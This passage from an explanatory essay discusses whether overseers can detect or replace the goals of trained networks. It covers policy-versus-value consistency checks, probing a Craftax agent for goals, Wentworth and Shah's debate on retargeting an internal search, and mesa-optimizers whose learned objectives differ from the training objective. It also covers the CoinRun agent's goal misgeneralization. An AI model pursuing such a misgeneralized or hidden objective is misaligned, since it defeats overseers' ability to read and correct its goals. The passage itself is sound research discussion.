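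These methods don't require anyone to find out what goal the network has learned, because people wrote the planner's objective and the network stays close enough to the planner that the difference is harmless. At least for small systems, they are a strong counterexample to the claim that overseers cannot replace what they lose when the search is removed. They are hard to apply to chess, because a chess move can't be slightly wrong the way a valve setting can, and moving one pawn can change the best move completely. For a language model, there is usually no planner with a reliable objective to compare it with.

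### Moving objects and comparing outputs

An overseer with no search to inspect can still change the environment and watch what the network does. Changing the value of a reward is a poor test because, as LoCA would lead us to expect, the network would keep acting as before whether it had learned to seek coins or walls. Moving the coin is much more informative because the two goals then require different actions. But it is hard to know what to move. If ten features might be the real goal, there are 45 pairs to tell apart, and a realistic environment has far more features.

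Comparing the policy with the value function is cheaper and needs no hypothesis about the goal. Grupen and colleagues turn the values of the next positions into a second policy, giving each move a share proportional to *e* raised to its value. They then measure how far the ordinary policy π is from this value-based policy π_v:

KL(π, π_v) = Σₐ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / π_v(*a*))

The measure is useful mainly for comparing positions or networks, because it can be above 0 even when the policy and π_v agree on the best move. For example, if one of two moves wins (+1) and the other loses (−1), π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 88%. For a policy that always plays the winning move, the measure is therefore 0.13.

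Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent would fail this kind of check at the passable wall, where the policy went on but the value function favoured staying. An auditor could use such contradictions to choose positions for offline search. But the check would not flag a policy and value function that had both learned to stop at the wall. Grupen and colleagues also propose a training method that reduced the mismatch by up to 76% and the average error in the values by up to 55%. In a system with a wrong goal, though, training for agreement might remove a warning sign and leave the goal unchanged.

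### Looking for a goal inside the network

Probes can recover future moves from Leela's network and routes from the Sokoban agent. Recovering a goal is a different task, because neither system's goal ever varied. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush, who also led the Sokoban study, looked for goals in an agent with many possible objectives. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by model-free reinforcement learning for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters.

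Bush trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it was trying to do next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the agent's observations, because what the agent can see and is carrying usually makes the next sensible task obvious. The results therefore gave no evidence that the activations store a separate goal. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals either.

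Li and colleagues had a similar difficulty with language models. Their probes could detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning contained a particular step, but a text classifier did about as well. Removing one of the probes' directions changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests the direction had some effect on the verdict, though the difference from chance was small.

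Bush had more success editing the Craftax agent's weights. Bush trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows only, and a penalty that kept the weights close to their old values. Bush then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the retrained one.

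Changing a small part of the network can redirect its behaviour, but an overseer can't learn the original goal from this, and finding the right weights required retraining with a known reward. Different goals also used partly different weights, and Bush found no common place where one could write in any goal. Bush interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range planning that someone could direct to a new goal. Bush studied only one small agent, and another method might find something that these probes missed.

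If that interpretation is right, the network may not contain a goal to find. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a goal that a system represents and uses to choose its actions, and a "behavioural objective", which is whatever its behaviour appears to maximise. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without representing that aim. Similarly, a network made of reflexes might run to the wall in every level without representing a goal that probing could detect. Overseers would then have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

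### Could an internal search be given a new goal?

Wentworth (2022) is more optimistic about what interpretability could do. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a capable AI system contains a general-purpose search that can work towards many different goals, as well as internal concepts matching the ones people care about. Researchers with good enough tools would find the concept they want, such as the user's intention, find the search, and connect the two. The system would then pursue the intended goal regardless of what it had learned in training. If this worked, amortization would not hide goals for long, since people could locate the goal inside the network, read it, and replace it.

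Wentworth acknowledges that people would still have to choose the right goal, and that a small mistake could be disastrous if the system is superintelligent. They might also need to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly developed search process with a bad goal could do harm.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubts that future systems will contain such a search. He argues that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so finding a good plan depends mostly on which plans it generates. If the process that generates plans is tuned to the old goal, replacing the goal used to rank them will have little effect.

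Shah and Wentworth discuss A*, a standard search algorithm that ranks partial routes by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. The estimate is a heuristic for reaching a particular goal, so Shah argues that changing the goal requires changing the heuristic, and that nobody knows how to do this for a heuristic as complex as a powerful AI would need. Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any destination. Many heuristics would then depend on the environment and not on the goal.

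Wentworth also points out that people can switch between very different tasks, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating online debates. Much of this involves setting subgoals and searching for ways to reach them. Wentworth would therefore replace only the goal of the outermost search and leave it free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepts that a trained system could work this way and sees no strong reason the method would fail on one that did. But Shah expects real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

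Another commenter gives the example of asking Stockfish to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. The search algorithm could take the new goal, but its endgame tables and its heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win would be useless. Another objection is that even if the changed system worked, it might lose out to systems whose heuristics were made for their goals. A third commenter thinks this matters less, because people with such tools could probably change all the relevant systems.

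The experiments with game-playing programs mostly support Shah. In Tamassia and Böhmer's changed mazes, for example, outdated value estimates misled a search that had the right reward. But these programs trained for one goal, so nothing in their training favored learning heuristics that work for many goals. Language models train on a much wider range of tasks, and nobody has yet shown whether they contain the kind of search Wentworth has in mind.

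### When training produces its own optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues explain why a network might develop an internal search. If a network searches for outputs that score high on an internal objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective its mesa-objective. Training selects the network for its results and doesn't set the mesa-objective directly, so the mesa-objective can differ from the training objective.

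Their argument starts from the idea that good performance requires a certain amount of optimization, which can take place in training or when the network makes a decision. Let P be the total that training can supply, N the number of situations that each need a different solution, and *x* the amount the network does for itself in each situation. If it costs training *f*(*x*) to produce a network that can do this, the total for each situation is

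(P − *f*(*x*)) / N + *x*

Suppose P is 1,000, and training uses 400 of it to produce a network whose own search contributes 10 in each situation. With 10 situations, training alone supplies 100 to each, while the network with its own search gets only 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, training alone supplies 10, and the network with its own search gets 6 + 10 = 16. Internal search is better above 40 situations. The units are imaginary, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy, but it shows why varied tasks might favour learned search.

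Adding a hand-written search such as MCTS reduces the need for the network to develop its own. Distillation probably increases that need, because it rewards the network for reproducing the results of a search it can't run. The look-ahead in Leela's network is consistent with this, although it falls well short of a full internal optimizer. If distillation did produce a full internal optimizer, the developer would have replaced a search whose objective can be read with one whose objective nobody wrote.

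Limiting the network's computation might prevent it from learning an internal search, which takes many steps. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that penalizing computing time may also favour simple proxies in whatever optimizers do arise, because a proxy is a kind of precomputed answer. An agent that cares directly about food, for example, doesn't need to work out that eating helps it survive and have offspring. The pressure to save computation that makes amortization attractive could therefore make wrong goals more likely as well as harder to read.

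### Whether the network is safer anyway

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that a search with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether its reward is right. An amortized system can only generalize from the solutions it trained on, so it should stay close to its past behaviour. If those solutions contain nothing dangerous, a bigger network and more training should make the system safer by bringing its behaviour closer to them.

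Millidge also expects amortized systems to improve gradually and predictably, with diminishing returns from extra computation. Researchers might then be able to describe, before deployment, how these systems behave in unfamiliar situations. Developers could also influence what the systems do through their training data as well as their reward. On this view, a goal that is hard to read matters less, because the system has little ability to pursue it in new ways.

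There is evidence for this in chess, where networks trained on Stockfish's moves played much worse on unusual boards, while Stockfish itself adapted easily. A planner with a learned reward for reaching the wall would also be more dangerous than a network with the same goal, because it could find new ways to get there. But an agent can stay close to its past behaviour and still competently do the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the right just as it had in training. In a system that controls something important, a familiar action in the wrong situation could do great harm.

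Millidge identifies misgeneralization as the main risk, but adds in a postscript that some problems may be so hard to solve any other way that training builds a direct optimizer inside the amortized network. People might then overestimate how safe the system is and underestimate how far its abilities extend. Millidge thought such an optimizer would be difficult to build in networks with a fixed number of steps and no recurrence, though a language model could pass information between steps through the text it writes. The Sokoban agent later showed that a small recurrent network can learn to plan without a built-in search. Researchers could read its plans with simple probes, which is encouraging, but they already knew that its goal was to put boxes on targets.
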